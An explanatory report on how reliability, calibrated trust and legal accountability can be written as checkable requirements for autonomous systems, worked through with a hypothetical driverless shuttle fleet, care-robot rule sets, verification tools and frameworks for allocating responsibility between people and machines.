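# Trust, reliability and legal accountability as requirements for autonomous systems

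## What the three requirements mean and why they are set together

An autonomous system is a machine or software that decides and acts with little or no human supervision. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind, and some drones and care robots also qualify. Anyone who builds, buys or licenses a system that can hurt people must meet three requirements. The system must work dependably. The people around it must rely on it to the right degree, which may be less than they are inclined to. If it does harm, an identifiable person or organisation must be legally accountable.

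In an ordinary vehicle, reliability, trust and legal accountability all involve the driver. She handles what the designers did not foresee, decides how far to trust the brakes, and is the person the police and victims pursue when something goes wrong. Without a driver, somebody has to settle all of this in advance, on paper and in software.

In a hypothetical example, a small company has bought 40 driverless shuttles from a manufacturer and runs them on the streets of one town. The shuttles cover 2 million miles a year in total, or 50,000 miles each. Four remote supervisors are on shift, each assigned ten shuttles. They work away from the vehicles and respond when a shuttle requests help.

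### The terms

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A lift that opens its doors at each floor is automated, while a shuttle that meets a removal van across its lane, assesses the gap and goes round is autonomous. An autonomous system's *operating domain* (called the "operational design domain" in the industry) is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. For the shuttles, that might be mapped town streets, at low speed, without snow.

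*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what it should, for a stated time or distance, under stated conditions. The distance matters because small chances of failure add up. If each shuttle gets through any given mile without an unplanned stop 9,999 times out of 10,000, the fleet will have about 200 unplanned stops a year. A particular shuttle has less than a one per cent chance of completing its 50,000 miles without any (0.9999 to the power of 50,000 is about 0.007, if the miles are independent). Reliability also differs from safety, since a shuttle that never leaves the depot injures nobody but provides no service.

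*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system and be vulnerable to what it does. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) adds that this holds whether or not the person can monitor or control the system. A passenger who boards a driverless shuttle and opens a book trusts it, and so does a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing in front of it, even though she isn't a passenger. *Calibrated trust* means relying on the system where it performs well and not where it performs badly.

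*Trustworthiness* consists of the demonstrable properties of a system that would justify trusting it, such as a test record of stopping for pedestrians at night. A friendly paint scheme may lead people to trust a system but is not evidence that they should. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the term. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* defines it as the demonstrable likelihood that a system performs as designed. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a roadmap from a British research programme, uses a broader definition, which requires design, engineering and operation to produce good outcomes and reduce harmful ones. A shuttle that perfectly carries out a bad specification would meet the first definition but not the second. Reliability alone is not enough on either view. It is one of eight qualities in the literature review *Assessing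 Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), along with others such as security, usability and "regulatability".

*Responsibility* here means moral responsibility, which makes a person deserve blame or praise for an outcome. An engineer who knew that the shuttles' cameras worked poorly in low sun and told nobody is morally responsible, even if the matter never reaches a court. *Legal accountability* means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer in law for what a system does, so if a shuttle runs a red light, the police know which company to summon. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm, such as a cyclist's broken wrist. Engineers can design for accountability if someone states it as a requirement. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* offers the requirement that an enquiry must be able to trace every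 decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

People outside the company need grounds to believe all this before the shuttles run. *Assurance* is the structured evidence that gives them those grounds. Engineers often set it out as an assurance case, which here would include the company's track tests, simulation results and supervisor training records. Dstl cautions that assurance guarantees nothing. *Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets stated requirements, such as a transport regulator's permit for the 40 shuttles to carry the public.

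### Why none of the three can stand in for another

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must watch the road throughout, so it is not an autonomous system in the sense above, but it shows what happens when people rely too much on a machine that usually works. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines two crashes from early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been busy with the infotainment system; a car just ahead of him had swerved clear. In Philadelphia, a driver who was impaired by alcohol and probably on her phone hit stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died.

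The investigators found that the drivers in both crashes had relied too much on the automation. The Fords' collision avoidance probably could not handle stationary cars at night and at highway speed, so any claim that the system was reliable has to specify an attentive driver as a condition. Ford shares the blame for the drivers' inattention. Its driver monitor reset the distraction timer after a brief glance at the road, and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. More miles of smooth steering would not have fixed this problem, and might well have made the drivers watch the road less.

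Waymo's taxis have no driver whose attention can lapse, and they had driven more than 100 million miles without one when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation of its choice, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams until Waymo paused the service. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. In Fortune (2025), he called it an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many taxis needing help at once.

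The shuttle company has the same weakness. If every traffic light in town fails and all 40 shuttles ask for help at once, each supervisor gets ten requests. At half a minute per request, the last shuttle in each queue waits five minutes for an answer and holds up the cars behind it, no matter how much the public trusts the service.

A system can also work well and be trusted while the law has no way to hold anyone accountable for it. In autumn 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. In a post quoted by Newsday (2025), they wrote that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". The officers could easily identify the company but had no procedure for penalising it. A California law effective 1 July 2026 lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" but no fine, whereas Arizona and Texas let police cite robotaxis, according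 to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. If the U-turn had injured a cyclist, the question would have been who should pay damages, and much of the law on that subject developed when every vehicle had a human driver.

### Three gaps that open when machines decide

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), a group from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, traced these problems to common causes. They described three gaps: between what designers intend and what they specify, in moral responsibility, and in legal liability. They attributed all three to the complexity and unpredictability of both the system and its surroundings, and to people having handed decisions over to the system.

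The gap between intention and specification, called the *semantic gap*, is hardly a problem for a company with human drivers. It can tell them to be sensible and rely on them to know, for example, that crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry is usually all right. A machine needs that judgement built in, and nobody can list every situation that a town street will produce. Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of written rules, but their behaviour can be erratic. A vision system might rate an object 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 per cent likely to be a road sign in the next, though a person could not tell the two frames apart. Designers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they could not write down, which may be no easier than writing it down. They can narrow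 the gap by keeping to mapped streets, adding redundant sensors or putting a human back in charge of hard cases, but each of these costs money or gives up part of what the system was for.

The *responsibility gap* is the difference between helping to cause an outcome and deserving blame for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people deserve blame only if they had relevant control over the action and knew enough about it and its likely consequences. Suppose a shuttle brakes hard for a shadow and a standing passenger falls. The supervisor was dealing with another vehicle, the operating company had followed the manual, and the manufacturer's engineers may be unable to explain why the software registered an obstacle. All of them contributed to the fall, though perhaps none controlled or foresaw it.

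The gap is narrower than it first appears, however, because negligent ignorance is no excuse. An engineer who skipped the shadow tests cannot defend himself by saying he did not know. Burton and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Before launch, a mixed team works through difficult cases, such as breaking the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, and revises its judgements and principles until they are consistent. This gives the manufacturer more understanding and control, and therefore more responsibility, though Burton and colleagues concede that it does not cover harm arising from events after the design stage.

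The *liability gap* follows from how English law and other common-law systems treat vicarious liability, the rule that an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit at work. If a bus driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the driver has committed a tort (a civil wrong), and the bus company is liable too, even if the company itself did nothing wrong. When software drives a shuttle instead, the company has nothing to be vicariously liable for, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. The cyclist has to prove that the company was itself careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the shuttle, which is rarely true of a company that followed the manufacturer's guidance.

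The cyclist's remaining claim is against the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. But the cyclist must still show a defect, and the producer is not liable if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if the science of the day could not have revealed it. If every claim fails, the cyclist bears the loss. Under the same rules, a company gains by replacing drivers with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues therefore want a statute that treats the system as a person solely to make its user liable.

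The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the vehicle's insurer liable, so a cyclist hit by a self-driving vehicle within the Act can claim against the insurer. The Act does not cover other autonomous systems, and lawyers differ on how much that matters. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has warned of harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms, is less worried. He told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI".

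Both can be right. Lavy's point means that the victim will usually find somebody to sue, but the victim may not win. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm summary of the taskforce's draft, the victim usually bears the loss unless someone was negligent or had promised a result. The main exception is for defective physical products.

### Where the combined approach came from

The argument for handling these matters together and early predates the account of the gaps. In *Misplaced Trust?*, Fisher, Reed and Savirimuthu (2015) argued that the basic technology for driverless cars already existed, but that developers had neglected human factors (the study of how people use and interact with systems), the law, and formal verification (proving mathematically that software matches its requirements). They wanted all three to be central to design straight away.

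Verification shows why the disciplines depend on each other. Fisher and others had proved that the software agent controlling an unmanned aircraft made the decisions that the Rules of the Air expect of a pilot. To do the same for a car, they needed a clear description of how a human driver ought to behave, which computer scientists cannot write alone. Fisher and colleagues also expected the 1987 Act to make the manufacturer liable if malfunctioning software made a car speed up and crash. Burton's group later doubted that the Act covers software delivered later over the internet.

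In 2020, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funder, put £33 million into a Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, including £12 million for a coordinating Hub at Southampton. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the aim as systems that are "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six projects, one each on functionality, resilience, security, verifiability, trust, and governance and regulation. Each project was to draw on several disciplines.

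American researchers had reached a similar conclusion. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) reported on three workshops where certification, liability and over-trust came up as unsolved, interdependent problems. They found no national research programme working on them.

The British programme did not settle even the first practical step, saying what the system must do. In *Trustworthiness by design*, Moreau and Mousavi (2024) judged that specifying requirements for autonomous systems "remains more a craft than a science". They noted that developers of machine-learning applications often specify optimisation and efficiency measures when they should state quality requirements that relate to the needs of the people concerned.

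## Writing requirements that can be checked

A requirement is checkable if the shuttle company and a sceptical outsider would agree, from the same evidence, on whether the shuttles have met it. An aim such as "pedestrians should be able to trust our shuttles" is not checkable, because two inspectors could watch the same shuttle for a week and reach opposite verdicts.

### From an aim to a test

The company can write a checkable requirement in five steps. First, it lists the people affected. These include pedestrians, some of whom are children or cannot see the shuttle's lights, and drivers delayed behind a hesitant shuttle. Second, it restates the aim as observable behaviour. For a pedestrian, calibrated trust means crossing when the shuttle is waiting for her and holding back when it is about to move. Third, it names the conditions: mapped town streets without snow, by day and night, at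 up to 20 mph.

The requirement then needs a measure and a threshold. Suppose 100 volunteers meet a shuttle in a mock street. At least 95 must hold back when it signals, by light and sound, that it is about to move, and at least 90 must cross when it signals that it is waiting. Before the trial, the company also writes down which results would count as failure, in this case six or more people stepping out at the wrong moment, or eleven or more staying on the kerb when they could have crossed.

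Engineers cannot determine whether 95 is high enough, because that depends on how much risk the town will accept. The first threshold is stricter because someone who steps out when they should wait can lose a leg, while someone who waits unnecessarily loses a few seconds. Volunteers with poor sight also need a separate trial. If the five people who stepped out were the only blind volunteers, the shuttle would pass with 95 and still be dangerous to blind people in town.

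### Why ordinary wording fails

In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama and colleagues explain why the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, can't serve as a ready-made set of requirements for a shuttle. Rule 163 tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left as soon as possible, but not to "cut in". Human learners find out what this means from an instructor, who spends much of the time on special cases.

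A requirement for how a shuttle passes a cyclist needs numbers so that it can be checked. The company could require the shuttle to start moving back in once its rear is 10 metres past the bicycle, and no more than four seconds after that. But if a van is parked just ahead, this rule would make the shuttle swerve in and straight out again. The company would then add an exception for parked vehicles, and perhaps another for a cyclist who speeds up.

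Whether a shuttle obeys a rule can also depend partly on what other people do. Under the Code, drivers should not "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". The company therefore has to assume something about the other driver, such as that he is keeping to the speed limit.

It is easy to make such assumptions without noticing. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of software that generates a warehouse robot's controller directly from a specification, which requires the robot never to hit a wall. The software allows for the worst case, in which the walls move and hit the robot, and reports that no controller can meet the requirement. Once the engineers add the assumption that walls stay still, the software can produce one. Other assumptions, such as that drivers obey the speed limit, are often false. A requirement should therefore come with a list of its assumptions,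 because it guarantees nothing where they don't hold.

Spelling out everything that common sense would supply also complicates a specification. When engineers checked the specification of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, they got a false alarm because the specification was incomplete. They removed the alarm by making the specification "much more complex".

A clear requirement can still produce a useless machine. In a busy market square where people wander across the road, a shuttle is safest if it waits until the way is completely clear, which might mean until the stalls close. A human driver would creep forward until people made room. A shuttle that never moves would satisfy a safety requirement, so the company also needs a requirement about making progress. It will not find a general formula for balancing the two. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance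 et al.) discusses the same square and concludes only that the right trade-off may depend on the application and the local culture.

### Rules with exceptions

Much of what the Highway Code leaves to common sense consists of exceptions, and SLEEC rules are a way of writing them down. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of norm that a machine working among people might breach. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, using the example of a robot that helps people dress.

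A single norm, such as dignity in adult care, can imply many specific behaviours. A care robot might address a woman by her preferred title, keep her personal information confidential unless she agrees to share it, and let her make her own tea if she likes. It might also leave doors open so she can move about, and help her put on religious vestments.

Every SLEEC rule specifies a trigger, a response to be completed within a set time, and any exceptions that replace or cancel that response. For example, when the user asks for the curtains to be open, the robot opens them within 30 minutes, unless she is undressed. A further exception might apply if she is distressed, in which case the robot warns her that people can see in but still opens the curtains. If she is both undressed and distressed, the last exception takes precedence.

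To find the exceptions, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users first agree on the principles that matter. They match each principle to things the machine can detect or do, and write simple rules. Then they look for cases where following a rule would violate one of the principles or conflict with another rule, and refine the rules to deal with them. Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to settle everything, and accept that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

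Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through the process for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot cannot detect "autonomy", so the team needed a stand-in. They chose whether the user assents to a call for help, which voice recognition can pick up. Two of the resulting rules were:

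- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for a set time.

The two rules can conflict, although each looks sensible. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds just afterwards, the robot must call within two minutes but must not call until the ban ends. The proposed remedy is to shorten the ban from three minutes (four in the paper's table of rules) to one, which leaves time for the fire call.

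The second rule has a worse fault on its own. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person most needs it. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive users. The robot must then be able to tell whether a user is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, so correcting the rule adds a feature to the robot. The corrected rule still has a gap, because once the minute is up it neither requires nor forbids a call for someone who is conscious and still refusing. The designers would need another rule for that case.

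### Finding faults in the rules

A careful reader can find such faults in two rules, but the number of combinations makes this very hard with 30 rules and their exceptions, so researchers have built software to help. SLEEC-TK, which Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) describe in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification*, translates rules into a mathematical notation for timed sequences of events. It then compares the rules in pairs to check for conflicts and redundancies.

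A second tool, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), examines the whole set of rules at once. It turns questions about the rules into logical formulas, uses a solver to look for a sequence of events that satisfies them, and translates the result back into readable terms. Let L(R) be the set of all sequences of events that obey a set of rules R.

- A rule r is *redundant* if every sequence that obeys the other rules also obeys r, or L(R∖r) ⊆ L(r).
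- If P is the set of sequences in which the machine does its job, the rules are *over-restrictive* when L(R) ∩ P is empty.
- If C is the set of sequences in which something unacceptable happens, the rules are *insufficient* when L(R) ∩ C is not empty.
- Rules have a *situational conflict* if events can reach a point where nobody has yet broken a rule but every possible continuation breaks one.

A rule about opening the curtains can be redundant. Suppose that, unless the user is undressed, the robot must signal as soon as she asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A separate rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. If the limit after the signal were 40 minutes, the separate rule would no longer be redundant.

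Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool took less than a minute on each project and found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. These total 68, but the abstract gives 62. The difference happens to equal the number of further concerns that the rule-writers dismissed as spurious.

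Two of the projects involved cars:

| Project | Purpose | Rules | Conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictions | Insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCar | Makes self-driving cars give priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| SafeSCAD | Keeps drivers attentive in cars that share control with them | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The rules for SafeSCAD would have prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes. The AutoCar team added 20 rules to fix its problems, more than doubling its rule set. Across all nine projects, 60 per cent of the changes were new rules and 10 per cent were deletions. Each addition can create new conflicts, so a team has to run the check again after every round of repairs.

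The 20 conflicts are the most persuasive result, because the people who wrote the rules had reviewed them and missed every one. Each conflict arose only in narrow circumstances, so it would have been hard to spot. It is less clear how much the tool improves the final rules, because no comparison group did the same work without the tool. The rule writers and the tool's developers also wrote the paper together, although they worked in separate groups. The tool misses some conflicts that arise through chains of rules, and it can test for insufficiency only against concerns that somebody has written down.

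Formal checking cannot establish whether the rules are good ones. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into a form that standard logic solvers can read, includes a warning that the whole system still needs an ethical review. Some conditions are also matters of degree. A shuttle passenger may be slightly uneasy or terrified, and a rule based only on whether she is distressed treats the two alike. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose using fuzzy logic, which allows a condition to be partly true. Someone would still have to decide how much distress should make the shuttle stop.

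A consistent set of rules also doesn't prove that a machine obeys them. Compliance has to be verified separately, or enforced by software while the machine runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes the second approach.

### Scores that hide failures

A buyer or regulator may want a single figure for how trustworthy a system is. Chance and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the qualities they found into eight groups: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability and ethics. They then outlined an assessment in six stages:

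1. Regulators, developers, users and others with a stake choose the qualities relevant to the application and rate the risk attached to each one.
2. The assessors find a standard and a measure for each quality, or agree on one where none exists.
3. They test each quality, using several independent methods where the risk is high.
4. They judge whether the evidence is consistent and sufficient for the risk.
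5. They present the results.
6. They send the system back for more work on any quality that falls short, and may monitor in use those that pass.

For the fifth stage, Chance and colleagues suggest a radar plot, a chart with one axis for each quality and a dashed line marking the minimum. In their invented example, the chart shows that a swarm of robots does well on task performance but misses the minimum for idle rate, because too many robots have nothing to do.

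An average would conceal a failure in one quality. Suppose the shuttle scores 90 out of 100 on seven of the eight qualities and 20 on security, against a minimum of 60 for each. Its average is 81, well above the minimum, even though a competent hacker could take over the vehicle. Counting security twice only lowers the average to 74. Even a security score of zero would leave the unweighted average at 79, so with these scores no failure in a single quality could pull the average below the minimum.

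Chance and colleagues also propose a star rating for the public, which could have the same problem. The lowest rating requires one assessment method and minimum compliance with standards, and suits only low-risk uses. The highest requires at least two diverse methods, full compliance and extensive work on calibrating users' trust. But the assessors award stars on evidence "viewed cumulatively across the spectrum of required qualities". If that means adding the evidence up, thorough tests of usability could make up for limited tests of security. The rating would be safer if it were based on a system's weakest quality. Otherwise, a shuttle could be sent back at the sixth stage for more work on its security and still show passengers a high rating.

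### Six requirements for the shuttles

The company therefore sets pass-or-fail requirements and does not combine them. All six apply within the operating domain described above.

| Short name | Aim | Requirement | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Reliability | A shuttle that halts in a traffic lane moves off or pulls in within 60 seconds, unless a working signal, a queue or a passenger stop explains the halt. The fleet may break this rule 200 times in a year of 2 million miles. | A 201st breach in the year |
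| Injuries | Reliability | The fleet has no more than two collisions in a year of 2 million miles in which anyone is hurt, whoever is at fault. | A third such collision in the year |
| Supervisors | Calibrated trust | In a simulator drill, each remote supervisor approves at least 90 of 100 safe manoeuvres that shuttles propose, and rejects at least 19 of 20 unsafe ones. | A supervisor who rejects 11 safe manoeuvres or approves 2 unsafe ones |
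| Pedestrians | Calibrated trust | In a street mock-up, at least 95 of 100 volunteers hold back when a shuttle signals that it is about to move, and at least 90 cross when it signals that it is waiting. Volunteers with poor sight have a separate trial with the same thresholds. | Six who step out, or eleven who stay on the kerb, in either trial |
| Approval | Legal accountability | A shuttle departs from its normal driving rules, for example to cross a solid line or a junction with dead traffic lights, only after a named supervisor approves. | One departure with no name in the log |
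| Answers | Legal accountability | Within five working days of a request from the police, an insurer or an injured person, the company names the organisation responsible and hands over the shuttle's record of the event. | One late or incomplete reply |

The threshold for Stops applies to the number of breaches the company counts. A fleet whose underlying rate was exactly one breach per 10,000 miles would exceed 200 breaches in nearly half of all years by chance. The company could have limited the underlying rate instead, but nobody can observe that directly.

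The requirement for supervisors has two thresholds because a single one would reward approving everything. A supervisor who did this would be right on 100 of the 120 manoeuvres, or 83 per cent, but would let through all 20 unsafe ones. A supervisor's approval covers one part of the wider requirement that an enquiry be able to trace every decision to a person.

The company can meet all six requirements on an ordinary day, but Stops and Approval conflict in a power cut. If all 40 shuttles halt at dead traffic lights with nowhere to pull in, Stops requires each one to move within 60 seconds, while Approval forbids it to cross until a supervisor agrees. At half a minute per request, only the first two shuttles in each supervisor's queue of ten get an answer in time. The other 32 must break one of the two rules. If they all wait, that one power cut uses 16 per cent of the year's allowance for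 Stops.

The company considers three solutions. It could put enough supervisors on shift to answer 40 requests within a minute, but it would need 20 of them instead of four. It could relax Stops to allow a five-minute wait, but then the shuttles would block junctions just when the town's traffic was at its worst. It chooses the third, which is to add an exception to Approval:

*When a shuttle reaches a junction with dead traffic lights, it does not cross until a named supervisor approves, unless 45 seconds pass without an answer and the junction is clear, in which case it crosses at no more than 10 mph under the standing approval of the head of operations.*

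The word "clear" must also be defined with numbers, for the same reason as "cut in". If the junction does not clear, the shuttle waits and the company counts the wait as a breach of Stops, because it would rather cause a delay than an injury. A named person still answers for every crossing, but for some crossings that person is now the head of operations, who approved them in advance without seeing the junction.

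The company records all this in a log kept with the requirements. The entry lists the two rules, when they conflict, the old and new wording, and the company's reasons for rejecting the other two solutions. It also includes a test, a simulated power cut in which all 40 shuttles request help at once, and a commitment to review the exception after its first use on the road. The head of operations signs and dates the entry.

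## Dividing decisions and responsibility within the human-machine team

The exception for dead traffic lights makes the head of operations answerable for crossings that nobody at the company watches. Whether that is fair or safe depends on how the company divides decisions between its staff and its software. The staff and software form a *human-machine team*, in which at least one person and one autonomous system share a task and pass parts of it to each other.

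The division has to satisfy the traceability requirement in Gillespie's *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, under which an enquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder. Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, condensed it from legal opinion that included a review by the English and Scottish Law Commissions. Software that learns makes the requirement hard to meet, because nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Gillespie poses three questions that a design must answer before anyone can trust the team:

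- **Liability:** Can designers ensure that an identifiable person or organisation is liable for the consequences of every action, even when software keeps reallocating tasks?
- **Guidance:** What should designers, operators and regulators be told, so that each can identify who is responsible?
- **Trust:** How will the people who might be liable come to trust the system enough to do their jobs?

Trust is a practical concern for the shuttle company because a supervisor who expects to be blamed for whatever a shuttle does has good reason to refuse every request.

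### A chain of command for software

Gillespie answers the questions with a hierarchy called 4D/RCS (the letters stand for "real-time control system"), which engineers devised for military command structures. It consists of *nodes*, each of which takes in information, plans and acts. A node can be a person, a machine or a mixture, and it reports to only one node on the level above. The shuttle company could fill the five levels like this:

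| Level | Role in the hierarchy | At the shuttle company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human team leader | The remote supervisor |
| 2 | Interface between the leader and the machines | Her console |
| 3 | Manager that allocates tasks and resources | Software that assigns trips across the fleet |
| 4 | Managers of individual tasks | The trip planner in each shuttle |
| 5 | Resources | Steering, brakes and cameras |

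Suppose a shuttle comes up behind a removal van that blocks its lane. Its trip planner, a node at Level 4, works through seven steps:

1. **Take the task.** The fleet software has told the node to reach the next stop without blocking a lane for more than 60 seconds. The node checks that it has the authority to take this on.
2. **Sense.** It interprets the camera data as a stationary van with its rear doors open, beside a solid white line. It shares this with the levels above.
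3. **Update the world model.** It adds the van to its picture of the street.
4. **Predict.** It works out what would happen if it waited, squeezed past inside the lane or crossed the line.
5. **Rank the options.** Waiting would block the lane for too long, and squeezing past would leave a gap of 20 centimetres. Only crossing the line meets the criteria.
6. **Check authority.** The company's Approval requirement forbids a shuttle to cross a solid line unless a supervisor agrees.
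7. **Act or refer.** If the node had the authority to cross, it would now instruct the steering and brakes. If it had a lower-ranked option that it could take, it would take that. It has neither, so it goes into a fail-safe mode, which here means staying put with its hazard lights on, and informs its superior.

The fleet software cannot approve the crossing either, so the request goes up to the supervisor at the console. If she agrees, she extends the shuttle's authority to cover that one manoeuvre.

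The check at the sixth step depends on the node's *authorised power*, the range of actions it may take without referring to its superior. Everything outside that range is forbidden. This makes it much easier to trace responsibility. The person who set a shuttle's limits is answerable for what it does within them, and whoever approved an action beyond those limits is answerable for that action. Gillespie accepts that this makes safety the responsibility of whoever specifies which decisions must be referred to a superior. Specifying them is fairly easy for a brake, which has clear physical limits, but harder at the upper levels, where the limit is whatever a court would consider reasonable. Lawyers, social scientists and engineers would have to work together to turn that standard into something a machine can check.

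### Where machine learning may sit

Gillespie would allow machine learning in every part of a node except the part that checks authority and issues instructions. A learned system can recognise the van, predict the traffic or propose another route. The node then ranks its proposal alongside the others and puts the highest-ranked one through the same authority check. Designers need to take more care if a learned system does the ranking, because ranking often involves subjective judgements about priorities. They can use AI techniques to develop a tool for the authority check, but only if the tool stops learning once installed and always gives the same output for the same input.

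The effects of learning must also stay within the node that learns. If a shuttle's braking software learns to brake more gently to spare standing passengers, but the trip planner still assumes the old stopping distance, the planner will leave too small a gap. A console that learns its user's habits poses a similar danger. If a supervisor usually dismisses alerts about cyclists, the console might stop displaying them, even though she needs those alerts before she can accept responsibility for what the shuttle does.

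Limits on authority do not catch every mistake, because an action can be within a node's authority and still be wrong. Every shuttle is authorized to drive straight on at 15 mph. If its vision software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the authority check will let the shuttle drive into her. Gillespie acknowledges that world models can be incomplete or inaccurate, and claims only that the hierarchy helps engineers find such uncertainties and limit their effects. Engineers have used 4D/RCS in vehicles that cross rough ground, but Gillespie reports no trial of the human-machine version.

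One of the paper cases is a carebot, a robot that looks after an elderly woman at home. She is the team leader, and a health care provider leases her the robot and maintains it. She has a legal right to refuse when the robot offers her an approved medicine, and the robot would legally be committing assault if it forced her to take it. Its authorised power therefore lets it offer the medicine but not administer it against her will. If she refuses, the interface has the robot offer it again in five minutes. After several refusals, it alerts someone outside the home, because the decision now needs human medical judgement.

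This arrangement suits a person who is physically frail but mentally sharp. If she is confused, she is the leader in name but cannot lead. The hierarchy doesn't show whether the person in charge is capable of leading, so the designers need another way to find out.

### Drawing who is responsible for what

The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* distinguishes tracing responsibility from allocating it. Tracing means following an outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating means assigning people's roles beforehand and working out who would be liable or morally responsible if something went wrong.

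Both require people to say which sense of responsibility they mean. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To see how they differ, suppose that the supervisor approves the crossing and the shuttle knocks down an oncoming cyclist who was in the camera's blind spot.

| Sense | Meaning | After the collision |
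|---|---|---|
| Causal | Someone or something was one of the causes | The supervisor, the shuttle and the van driver who blocked the lane |
| Role | A role comes with tasks, moral duties or legal duties | The shuttle's task of detecting cyclists; the company's duty of care towards them |
| Legal liability | Someone must pay compensation or face a penalty | The company, if a court finds that it was careless |
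| Moral | Someone deserves blame or praise | A manager who knew about the blind spot and did nothing |

A machine can be a cause and have tasks, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame. Causal responsibility covers many people because the definition of a cause is broad: a necessary element in some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By this definition, the van driver is a cause even if he had parked legally.

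Military teams also raise the question of whom someone is responsible to. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by such teams, draws on a declaration that treats responsibility as a relationship. It also adds a fifth sense of responsibility, how trustworthy a person or organisation is. In the cyclist's case, the supervisor answers to the company for following its procedures, and the company answers to the cyclist for the quality of those procedures.

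Porter and colleagues consider a role fair only if it is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic role is having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) turns these ideas into a diagram. A team of specialists lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved, what each must do, and the resources each relies on. Arrows connect them, with labels such as "task", "legal duty", "uses" and "subordinate to". The team then asks how each action could go wrong, using prompts such as *missing*, *late*, *insufficient*, *overloaded*, *misassigned* and *conflicting*.

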